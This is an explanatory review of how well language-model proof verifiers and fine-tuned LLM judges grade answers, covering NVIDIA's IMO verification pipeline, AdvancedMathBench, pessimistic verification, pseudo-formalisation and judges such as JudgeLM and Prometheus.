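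NVIDIA adapted the method for the 2026 IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) describes how the team trained two specialist versions of a general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. One learned by imitation from 414,890 examples, including 236,360 analyses of proofs and 52,016 meta-verifications. The other learned to write proofs by reinforcement learning, with a reward similar to DeepSeek's but without the self-assessment term. The team didn't test a version without the meta-verification examples, so the effect of those examples is unknown.

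At the competition, the two specialists each checked every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. Official graders awarded the submission 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold. The system's verifiers had estimated about 32, as had a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Both estimates were too high on the same two problems, for which the graders gave one point per problem. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share.

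The strict acceptance rule did better than the estimated scores. The 16 judgements were never unanimous on either of those two problems, and the official graders gave full marks to all four proofs that passed.

The team also tested different acceptance rules on 300 difficult proofs, using the jury's verdicts as the correct answers.

| Verifiers | Full-mark judgements required | Missed errors | False alarms |
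|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning specialist | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Imitation specialist | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both specialists | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The specialists missed far fewer errors than the general model but rejected far more sound proofs. When the requirement is relaxed to 12 of 16, their results come close to the general model's, so much of the difference may come from strictness rather than a better ability to find errors.

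The 81.3% is possible even if most individual judgements were right. If each judgement had an independent 10% chance of marking down a sound proof, a panel of 16 would reject 81% of sound proofs. Some judgements may also have marked a proof down for a minor omission, which is enough to lower the score to 0.5.

NVIDIA could tolerate this many false alarms because a rejected proof could still be revised or submitted, while a wrongly accepted proof could end the search for a better one. The same rule would be a poor way to score a benchmark.

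Of the 25 proofs in the test that passed all 16 judgements, the jury gave 23 full marks and one 6 out of 7. It gave the remaining proof 0, because the argument relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a counterexample disproves its answer. The two specialists and the general model had judged this proof 24 times in total and gave it full marks every time, so a meta-verifier following DeepSeek's rules would have had no reported fault to check.

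## The AdvancedMathBench verifier and the balance between strict and lenient

Kong and colleagues, based mainly at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, built AdvancedMathBench in July 2026. A benchmark can't use a verifier as strict as NVIDIA's, so they had to limit both false alarms and missed errors. Models try to prove 245 university-level results in one part, ProverBench, and check 888 model-written proofs in the other, VerifierBench. Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier to grade the ProverBench answers, and measured both kinds of error after each stage of training.

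### Scoring the verdict and the reasons

To find proofs that were hard to judge, the team had Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model from the same laboratory, check each candidate several times. They kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. Experts with PhD-level training then annotated each of these proofs from start to finish, separating fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix.

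One of the proofs is meant to show that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. At one point it mixes up two sign conventions for curvature, which is a recoverable error. The last step is fatal because the proof has shown that any shortest curve must be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists.

Models had to give a verdict on each proof and explain it. Kong and colleagues scored the answers once on the verdict alone and once on how well the reasons matched the experts' notes, as judged by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Counting the reasons lowered the average rejection rate on flawed proofs from 57.5% to 45.2% and lowered balanced F1 by 9.0 points. Acceptance of sound proofs barely changed, since a model that correctly accepts a proof has no faults to explain. The table shows five of the eleven models.

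| Model | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Flawed proofs rejected, counting reasons | Balanced F1, counting reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 35.0% | 51.0 |
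| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 30.7% | 46.4 |

The 12.3 points understate how often the explanations were defective, because a correct rejection with a poor explanation still earns partial credit. According to the paper's appendix, a rejection earns 0.75 if it identifies the fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds a few false ones, and 0.5 if it misses the fatal error. Each defective explanation therefore loses either 0.25 or 0.5 points. To lose 12.3 points per 100 flawed proofs, the average model must have given between 25 and 49 defective explanations among its 57 or so correct rejections.

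### Omitted steps cause both kinds of error

GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 sound proofs, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to over-strictness. In their example, a verifier rejects a valid argument about stability because the argument uses a standard approximation without repeating the routine derivation. Such complaints are closer to nitpicks than to hallucinated faults.

Intern-S2 erred in the other direction. It rejected only 17 sound proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5. In total, GPT-5.5 made 207 mistakes and Intern-S2 made 268, so the two models differ less in how many mistakes they make than in which kind. (The counts don't fully agree with the percentages in the table, so they may cover slightly different sets of proofs.)

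The error both models missed most often was an unjustified leap, which accounted for 51 of GPT-5.5's 112 missed errors and 100 of Intern-S2's 251. GPT-5.5 therefore rejected some sound proofs for omitting a step and accepted some flawed proofs that also omitted one. In each case, the verifier has to decide whether a competent reader could fill the gap. Making it stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, it has to determine whether the missing step is true and how hard it is to prove.

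The benchmark's own standard is also strict. Models are prompted to "judge conservatively" when a step is plausible but under-justified, and a proof counts as fully correct only if the experts found no errors, even recoverable ones. A model that overlooks a small slip can therefore be marked as having missed an error.

Some apparent false alarms are also correct. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang et al., 2025) reviews cases where a model rejected an olympiad proof that human graders had given full marks.

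| Model | Rejections reviewed | Serious error that the graders missed | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The three stronger models mostly reported real faults, while the small Qwen model mostly hallucinated faults. The reviewers were judging their own method and had a reason to favour it, but the gap between the models is too wide for that bias to explain. VerifierBench's step-by-step annotation should leave fewer unnoticed errors than a single overall grade, though it probably still leaves some.

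The VerifierBench results date from July 2026 and include neither Claude Fable 5 nor any GPT-6 model. Models have since become much better at writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of this skill, four systems had scored 100% by 29 October.

It is less clear that checking ordinary written proofs has improved as much. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested 20 models, but their main results don't cover the GPT-6 or Fable models either. They planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 proofs for models to grade from 0 to 7. On a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, two human experts scored 0.76. No model in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without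 them, the best model scored 0.53.

### How each stage of training changed the error rates

Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2, the lenient model, with reinforcement learning. They tested each version on 94 VerifierBench proofs held out from training.

| Version | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1, counting reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2 before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 | 54.9 |
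| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 | 59.5 |
| Reward for reasons as well | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 | 62.6 |
| More hard proofs added | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 | 60.5 |
| Correct proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 | 72.2 |
| All eight passes must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 | 61.6 |

Rewarding only the verdict mainly made the verifier stricter. Its rejection rate rose by 15.7 percentage points for flawed proofs, but also by 10.6 points for sound ones.

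The next version was trained with a reward for its reasons, similar to the one DeepSeekMath-V2 introduced, and did slightly better on both rates. The meta-verifier gave full reward for matching the experts and partial reward for a correct rejection with weak reasons. The AdvancedMathBench paper lists the reward for the weakest reasons as 0.25 in its main text and 0.5 in its appendix. DeepSeek's scheme would give no reward for a correct rejection based only on invented faults, so it discourages guessing more strongly.

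The team then added more expert-annotated proofs, again choosing ones that were hard to judge. The verifier caught more errors but accepted only 56.8% of sound proofs, and balanced F1 fell back to 66.4. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the fact that most of the hard proofs were flawed.

A made-up example shows how this teaches the verifier to reject proofs. Suppose a certain kind of gap appears in 20% of sound proofs, where it is harmless, and in 10% of flawed ones. In a training set of 1,000 proofs, the best response to the gap depends on how many are flawed.

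| Flawed proofs in 1,000 | Sound proofs with the gap | Flawed proofs with the gap | Verdict that is right more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 50 | Accept |
| 800 | 40 | 80 | Reject |

The gap is evidence that a proof is correct in both sets. But in the second set, a verifier gets more reward by rejecting every proof that has the gap, and it will keep rejecting them when it is later given a more even mixture of correct and incorrect proofs.

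To correct this, the team added about 1,200 correct proofs. The models that had written flawed proofs revised them using the experts' suggested corrections, and the team kept the revisions that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 judged sound. Acceptance of sound proofs rose by 24.6 points, while rejection of flawed ones fell by only 2.8. This was the largest gain of any stage, and it was too large relative to the fall in rejection for leniency alone to explain.

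A likely reason is that a repaired proof differs from the flawed original only in the corrected part. A verifier that judges by style would give both the same verdict, so to tell them apart it has to examine the step that changed. OpenAI created a similar contrast for CriticGPT by inserting bugs into code rather than fixing errors. However, models rather than mathematicians confirmed the repaired proofs, so if both models overlook an error, training rewards the verifier for accepting the flawed proof.

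Correcting a verifier's strictness doesn't necessarily improve its judgement. Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on synthetic proofs with errors worth a known number of points. Without a reference solution, the original model graded proofs 3.4 points too low on average, and the trained one only 0.2 points too high. But agreement with the correct grades rose only from −0.11 to 0.06, so the trained model could still barely tell a good proof from a bad one.

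### What eight passes add

For the final version, Kong and colleagues ran the verifier eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs judged it correct. They took this rule, called pessimistic verification, from Huang and colleagues. Like DeepSeek's repeated analyses, it helps catch errors that a verifier finds only occasionally and that a majority vote would usually miss.

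At the single-pass rates in the table, eight independent passes would all accept a sound proof only 19% of the time (0.814⁸) and a flawed one less than 0.001% of the time (0.23⁸). The measured figures were 79.4% and 15%, so the eight passes had about the same effect as 1.1 independent passes on sound proofs and 1.3 on flawed ones.

The verifier evidently gives most proofs the same verdict every time. This consistency protects sound proofs from false alarms, but it also lets about one flawed proof in seven pass all eight checks. It is surprising because the team had selected proofs on which the untrained model's verdicts varied. Training seems to have made both the verifier's correct verdicts and its mistakes more consistent.

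NVIDIA's two specialist models rejected most sound proofs under the same rule, so the share of sound proofs the rule rejects has to be measured for each verifier and can't be predicted from single-pass accuracy.

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) required five passes. Their system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three general models. They write that if the verifier misses a critical error, running it a few more times would very likely catch it. This is their impression from long use, and they give no measurements. Kong and colleagues' result shows that it doesn't hold for every verifier.

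Varying what each pass checks can help more than repeating the same check. Huang and colleagues developed a method that first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad proofs, this raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from about 66% to 81.6%, but lowered the share of sound proofs accepted from 91.7% to 85.0%.

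The AdvancedMathBench verifier was also used to guide Gemini 3 Pro as it revised its answers to the 2025 olympiad. The model scored 13 points out of 42 without a verifier, 17 with twelve identical checks, and 22 with the progressive checks. The progressive checks also used about a quarter less computation than the identical ones. The olympiad has only six problems, so the difference between 17 and 22 could partly be luck.

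Another option is to combine different models. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used three cheap judges, each given a correct proof and a marking guide. A majority vote accepted 91.2% of the proofs that human graders had passed. When all three judges had to agree, human graders had passed 85.5% of the accepted proofs, the highest figure for any rule he tried. Unanimous approval was therefore wrong about one time in seven, if the human grades were right.

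### How much the score of 82.1 establishes

The final balanced F1 is based on 94 proofs. Kong and colleagues don't give the split, but 34 correct and 60 flawed proofs would match the final rates exactly, with 27 of 34 accepted and 51 of 60 rejected. In that case, the 95% intervals would be about 63% to 90% for acceptance and 74% to 92% for rejection, and the two-point drop in acceptance after the eight-pass rule would be less than one proof. The evidence is stronger for the large gain from adding correct proofs than for the final three-point gain from repeated checking.

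The comparison with GPT-5.5 may not be fair, because the trained verifier received a reference solution to each problem and it isn't clear whether GPT-5.5 did too.

Kong and colleagues claim that the verifier generalises to unseen proofs, but not that it generalises to unseen problems. Much of the training data consisted of other proofs of the ProverBench problems. That is a reasonable way to build a grader for a fixed set of questions, because the grader only has to judge new answers to them. But generalising to new proofs of the same problems is little evidence of how the verifier would do on an unseen theorem, and accuracy often drops on unseen questions.

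The held-out error rates also don't seem to apply to ProverBench as a whole. gpt-oss-120b wrote proofs for 45 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. If all 45 proofs were wrong, a verifier that misses 15% of flawed proofs should have accepted about seven, but the verifier accepted only one. It probably does better on ordinary bad proofs than on the held-out ones, which the team chose because they were hard to judge.

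This makes the benchmark's scores difficult to correct. GPT-5.5-xhigh, the best prover, scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems. With the held-out error rates, the correction formula from Lee and colleagues would raise this to 77%. But 77% is too high if the error rates on typical proofs are lower, and nobody has published those rates.

### Good provers can be poor checkers

The model that writes the best proofs may not be the best at checking them. Kong and colleagues report a rank correlation of only 0.214 between the two abilities, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones.

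The correlation between undergraduate proving scores and checking scores that count reasons depends on which models are included. It is 0.60 for the eleven models in the paper's main tables and falls to 0.28 without the two weakest provers. Weak models tend to do badly at both tasks, but among the stronger ones, skill at proving is a poor guide to skill at checking.

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Rank as prover | Balanced F1 as checker, counting reasons | Rank as checker |
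|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 64.5% | 1 | 64.9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 2 | 51.0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 3 | 65.1 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5% | 8 | 63.3 | 4 |

Claude Opus 4.8 ranks low as a checker because it accepted most of the flawed proofs. It may be unable to find the errors, or it may tend to accept gaps it could have filled itself. Balanced F1 can't distinguish between these explanations, and a stricter prompt might raise the model's rank. The proving scores are also uncertain because they come from the trained verifier.

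Outside mathematics, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. Two leading models for agentic work scored near chance.

### Rewriting a proof as separate blocks

Pseudo-formalisation, proposed in May 2026, changes the proof and leaves the verifier untrained. In a formal language such as Lean, every statement has one meaning and each lemma can be checked on its own. Most research mathematics is still hard to translate into Lean. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a compromise that keeps the separate parts but writes them in ordinary mathematical language. The method has four stages:

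1. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of blocks. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them, and names any other blocks it relies on. The model can also compare the new version with the original and repair differences.
2. The model checks each block separately, assuming that the blocks it relies on are correct.
3. A further call to the model, the calibrator, reads all the reported errors and decides which ones matter, according to a written description of how strict to be.
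4. The system repeats the process several times and combines the results pessimistically.

The blocks make it easier to notice when a proof treats an earlier result as stronger than it is. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The two passages are far apart in the original solution, but the rewritten version puts the exact earlier statement beside the lemma, and the verifier caught the mismatch.

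Short blocks also avoid the drop in accuracy that language models show on long inputs. On Hard2Verify, the set of competition proofs used by Pandit and colleagues, the average block stayed about the same length regardless of the length of the original proof.

The calibrator separates finding faults from deciding how much they matter. The AdvancedMathBench verifier learned the two together, so changing its training data affected both its strictness and its ability to find errors. With a calibrator, an author preparing a paper for publication can ask for every small gap, and someone running a benchmark can ignore them, without retraining a model.

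The paper compared the method with the same model checking the original proof directly.

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify, 200 competition proofs | GPT-5.4 mini, 8 runs | Both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalisation flagged 28% fewer correct steps |
| 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later disclosed | GPT-5.4 mini, up to 8 runs | Pseudo-formalisation found more of the errors and made fewer unmatched complaints, but both methods missed roughly 40% |
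| 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, with 24 errors found by referees | GPT-5.5, 1 run | Recall 66% against 54%, precision 77% against 76% |

The last test is the most demanding, because the verifier had to explain what was wrong as well as where. It is also very small, so the difference in recall amounts to about three errors. Further runs raised pseudo-formalisation's recall from 66% to 71%, or about one more error, and left direct checking almost unchanged. As with the AdvancedMathBench verifier, repeating a check mostly produced the same findings.

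In an ablation on Hard2Verify, rewriting the proof and then checking it in a single call did better than checking the original, so part of the benefit comes from stating the premises and conclusions explicitly. The full method did best, but it uses much more compute because it needs a translation and a separate call for every block. The runs with the full GPT-5.4 model skipped the repair step, and the runs with GPT-5.5 all reused one translation.

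The translator can hide a real error from the checker by filling a gap in the proof, or introduce a new one by misstating a premise. The rewritten blocks can also form a valid proof of the wrong statement, so for the research problems the team added a check that the proof addressed the question asked.

A formal proof checker doesn't remove the risk of mistranslation. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates written proofs into Lean and shows the writer where the argument fails. Of 56 fully correct proofs that participants wrote in its user studies, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

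## Fine-tuned judges that behave like classifiers for one task

The AdvancedMathBench verifier only has to grade answers to one set of problems. In 2023 and 2024, several groups trained small open judges for much wider use. These were meant to replace GPT-4, which was then the usual model for grading chatbots' answers. GPT-4 cost money for every judgement, its users had to send their data to OpenAI, and OpenAI could change the model at any time. The small judges came close to GPT-4 on the tests their developers published with them, but did much worse on many others.

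### Training JudgeLM to imitate GPT-4

*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) describes a typical example. The researchers took 105,000 questions from public collections, 100,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. They gathered answers from 11 open models and paired the answers at random. GPT-4 then scored both answers in each pair and explained its scores, at a total cost of about $4,000. The researchers used the training judgements to fine-tune Vicuna, an open chat model, in versions with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters.

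JudgeLM writes its two scores first, then its reasons if the user wants them. Without the reasons, the smallest version can judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight GPUs. In an experiment with less training data, Zhu and colleagues put the reasons first, and agreement with GPT-4 hardly changed (75.5% against 75.9%).

The fully trained JudgeLM judges agreed with GPT-4 on 81% of the test pairs at 7 billion parameters, 84% at 13 billion and 89% at 33 billion. One variant of the largest judge reached 90%. Zhu and colleagues note that this is higher than the agreement between people, which was at most 82% on a different benchmark. But JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's judgements, so the 90% measures how well it imitated GPT-4. Some of what it learned was the output format, since Vicuna-13B without this training failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of the questions.

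Zhu and colleagues also reported that JudgeLM generalised. About half of the questions in the test set for PandaLM, another small judge, belonged to categories missing from JudgeLM's own benchmark. On that test set, JudgeLM's 33-billion-parameter version agreed with human labels 75.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4 and 65.1% for JudgeLM's 7-billion-parameter version.

The paper reports one weakness, called format bias. When a judge trained without reference answers was given one, its agreement fell from 75.9% to 73.1%, although a correct answer to compare against should have helped. A judge trained with references reached 80.2%. Mixing both formats in the training data removed the problem.

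### The same judges on other tasks

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, March 2024) tested four of these judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus scores one answer against written criteria, and Auto-J can do either. The first three columns of the table show how often each judge made the right choice between two answers, with ties allowed. The last column shows the correlation between its scores and the reference scores.

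| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% (home) | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% (home) | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% (home) | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 (home) |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

The worst failures came from changing the scoring scheme. Prometheus chose correctly on 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs. Guessing among the two answers and a tie would get a third right, so Prometheus probably often failed to give a usable choice. It reached 54.2% when it scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores. Judges that already compared pairs lost less accuracy when they moved to another pairwise test, and Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

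Prometheus was the only fine-tuned judge that clearly beat GPT-4 on the judge's own test set, and GPT-4 had written the reference scores for that set. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 that Huang and colleagues used had a correlation of only 0.74 with those scores, compared with 0.86 for Prometheus. Prometheus's higher correlation therefore partly reflects how well it had learned the scoring patterns of one GPT-4 version under one prompt. JudgeLM's reported win over GPT-4 on the PandaLM test also depended on the GPT-4 version, since the newer one scored 75.8%, slightly above JudgeLM-33B.

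All four judges were trained on single questions and answers. On conversations with several turns, they were right 49% to 55% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

The four fine-tuned judges did worst on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes four sets of pairs in which the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. They chose correctly in 17% to 47% of these pairs, depending on the judge and the set, where chance is 50%. Results this far below chance mean that the judges systematically preferred the more polished answer. GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

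Huang and colleagues then prompted the judges to assess only one aspect of an answer, such as its factual accuracy. On factual errors in answers to questions, Auto-J was 58.3% accurate and GPT-4 72.5%. Auto-J was 59.6% accurate with its usual general prompt, so naming the criterion made no useful difference. The same was true of Prometheus, although its developers had designed it to apply different criteria. Huang and colleagues conclude that both judges had lost the ability to understand general instructions, but this contradicts their own result on a safety benchmark, where naming the criterion raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

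Prompt changes that often help general models didn't help the trained judges. Asking for reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 3 to 6 points and GPT-4's by 1, but JudgeLM and PandaLM still answered in their usual format. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on the PandaLM test from 68% to 41%. Examples also cut GPT-4's accuracy on that test by 11 points, so the judges' failure to follow the request for reasoning is better evidence that fine-tuning damaged them.

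### Verdict-writers and plain classifiers

Huang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning had turned each judge into a "task-specific classifier". A classifier assigns each input a label or a number. It writes no text, and it can't follow a new instruction. To test the idea, they trained three models on each of the four judges' training sets:

- Vicuna-7B, trained to write its verdict as text;
- Vicuna-7B with a new final layer that outputs only a label or score;
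- DeBERTa, an older and roughly 20 times smaller model, which also outputs only a label or score.

| Model | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing its verdict | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, as a classifier | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, as a classifier | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.835 |

The first model's ability to generate text gave it almost no advantage. The only large gap was in DeBERTa's score on the Auto-J test, probably because much of the material exceeded DeBERTa's 512-token limit.

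The three trained models also gave similar answers to individual questions. On the JudgeLM test, the F1 score between the predictions of any two trained models was 83 to 85, compared with 64 to 65 between a trained model and GPT-4. On the Prometheus test, the trained models' scores correlated with one another at 0.95 to 0.98, and with GPT-4's at 0.62 to 0.63.

The three models agreed with one another on the JudgeLM test more than their accuracy can explain. Accurate models will agree to some extent, but GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than any of the three and agreed with them much less.

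A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion for the Prometheus test. If two judges' scores correlate only because both follow the reference scores, their correlation with each other should be about the product of their correlations with the reference. For GPT-4 and the Vicuna that writes its verdict, the product is 0.742 × 0.826, or 0.61, close to the measured 0.63. For the two Vicuna models, it is 0.826 × 0.846, or 0.70, well below the measured 0.96. The trained models evidently made many of the same errors, few of which GPT-4 shared.

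This is good evidence that, on the judges' in-domain tests, a model that writes its verdict and a classifier learn almost the same way of scoring answers. If Vicuna had used its general abilities to reason about each case, it should have made different errors from a much smaller model that can't generate text.

### Small models, narrow data or the training method

The experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning destroyed an ability the models once had. Vicuna-7B was much weaker than GPT-4 and may never have been able to apply an unfamiliar criterion. Comparing the trained models with the same model before fine-tuning would settle this, but Huang and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also measured the similarity between the trained models only on the home tests.

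Using a larger model helped but didn't solve the problem. JudgeLM-33B scored 10 points higher than JudgeLM-7B on the PandaLM test. But when *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested JudgeLM-33B on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs, it scored 90.1% on chat and 39.7% on reasoning. JudgeLM's developers had reported 82.3% on the same reasoning category for their smallest version. The two teams may have prompted the judge or handled its ties differently, in which case its accuracy depends heavily on such details.

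A later experiment on image judges does include the untrained model. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on six datasets covering image safety, image quality and how well images matched a description. Every training example asked about a single image, but the team then asked the judges to choose between two. The table gives the safety scores, each the average of the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts.

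| Judge | One image, as in training | Two images, a new format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.5 | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 |

The fine-tuned judge did best in the familiar format but fell to about chance in the new one, where the untrained model did well. Fine-tuning can therefore remove an ability, even from a fairly large model trained on several tasks. The reinforcement-learning judge was trained on the same datasets and kept the ability, but it also had to reason before each verdict, while the fine-tuned judge learned to produce labels. Either the training method or the reasoning could explain the difference. The effect was smaller when the judges had to say which image better matched a description. The untrained model scored 59.4, the fine-tuned one 55.8 and the reinforcement-learning one 60.6.

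In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) identified a shortcut that fine-tuned judges had learned. The judges read a 30-step log of an AI agent playing a text game and name the step where it went wrong. The benchmark's developers had inserted the errors, and in 310 of the 311 logs the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning therefore gets those 310 logs right.

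Judges fine-tuned on these labels scored at least 99.7%, against 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error in place. Two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B lost 31 and 36 points, and two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 98 and 99. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points from the same change, so most of its weakness came from the training.

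Both narrow data and small models therefore contributed to the judges' failures. Narrow data can be fixed, as JudgeLM showed by mixing questions with and without reference answers.

### Sending the less confident half to GPT-4

Huang and colleagues proposed keeping the small judges for cases like their training data and using GPT-4 for the rest. Their method, CascadedEval, works as follows:

1. The small judge gives a verdict and the method measures how spread out its probabilities were for each word it wrote.
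2. It subtracts the same measure for the model from which the judge was trained, to isolate the confidence that comes from fine-tuning.
3. GPT-4 judges the less confident half of the cases again, and its verdicts replace the small judge's.

The measure of spread is entropy, averaged over the T words of the output:

−(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

Here pₜ(v) is the probability the judge gives to word v at position t. The entropy at that position is 0.06 if the judge gives 99% to one word and 1% to another, and 0.69 if it gives 50% to each. A lower value means the judge is more confident.

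| Test | JudgeLM-7B alone | With half sent to GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench (safety) | 82.8% | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM | 68.2% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J | 45.3% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| Average | 69.7% | 77.5% | 78.9% |

The combination came within 1.4 points of GPT-4 on average, for half of the GPT-4 fees plus the cost of running the small judge and its untrained version. Sending GPT-4 a random half of the cases would have given an average of about 74.3%, midway between the two judges, and more than half of the improvement over the small judge alone. Choosing the cases by confidence added about 3 points. Step 2, the subtraction, contributed little, because entropy alone identified correct verdicts about as well.

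Confidence was a useful but unreliable guide. On the Auto-J test, JudgeLM was right in only 56% of the cases about which it was more confident, and the method kept those verdicts. Huang and colleagues didn't report results on LLMBar, where a judge that prefers polished answers may be confidently wrong. The method also always keeps the judge's verdicts on half of the cases, even if none of them resembles the training data. It sends the other half to OpenAI, which brings back the privacy problem that small judges were supposed to solve.

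### Small models without judge training

Small general-purpose models have since become good enough to do some judging without special training. In June 2026, *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava) tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model judged whether solutions by two other models were correct, and a program checked its verdicts against the known answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 agreed with the program 89.55% of the time, and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini agreed 88.2% of the time.

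This task is easier than JudgeLM's, because the judges saw the correct answer and often only had to compare it with the answer in the solution. A judge can also be too lenient and still have high accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two models solved 95.5% and 82.5%, so a judge that accepted every solution would be about 89% accurate.

Accuracy also varied widely between subjects. Limited to ten tokens, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 95.9% of the mathematics questions but 58.7% of the general ones, which test common sense and knowledge of popular misconceptions. Laddha and colleagues suggest that its original training concentrated on mathematics. The gap was about 10 percentage points for Phi-4 and the larger Qwen3 models. Part of the difficulty was having to answer immediately. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, Qwen3-4B improved from 71% to 95% when it could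 reason first.

Changing the scoring scheme also affected these untrained models. Phi-4 ranked first at judging answers right or wrong but ninth at rating conversations from 1 to 5, where its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.21 with those of much larger models. A version of Phi-4 trained to reason reached 0.57. Poor transfer between scoring schemes alone is therefore not evidence that fine-tuning has damaged a judge.

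Laddha and colleagues also gave the judges six different instructions, including to be strict, lenient or especially concerned with safety. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points across them, which they count as robustness. Huang and colleagues had treated a similar lack of response as a defect. The cases differ because asking a judge to be lenient shouldn't change whether an answer matches the key, whereas asking it about toxicity changes the question.

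### Later judges trained on several tasks

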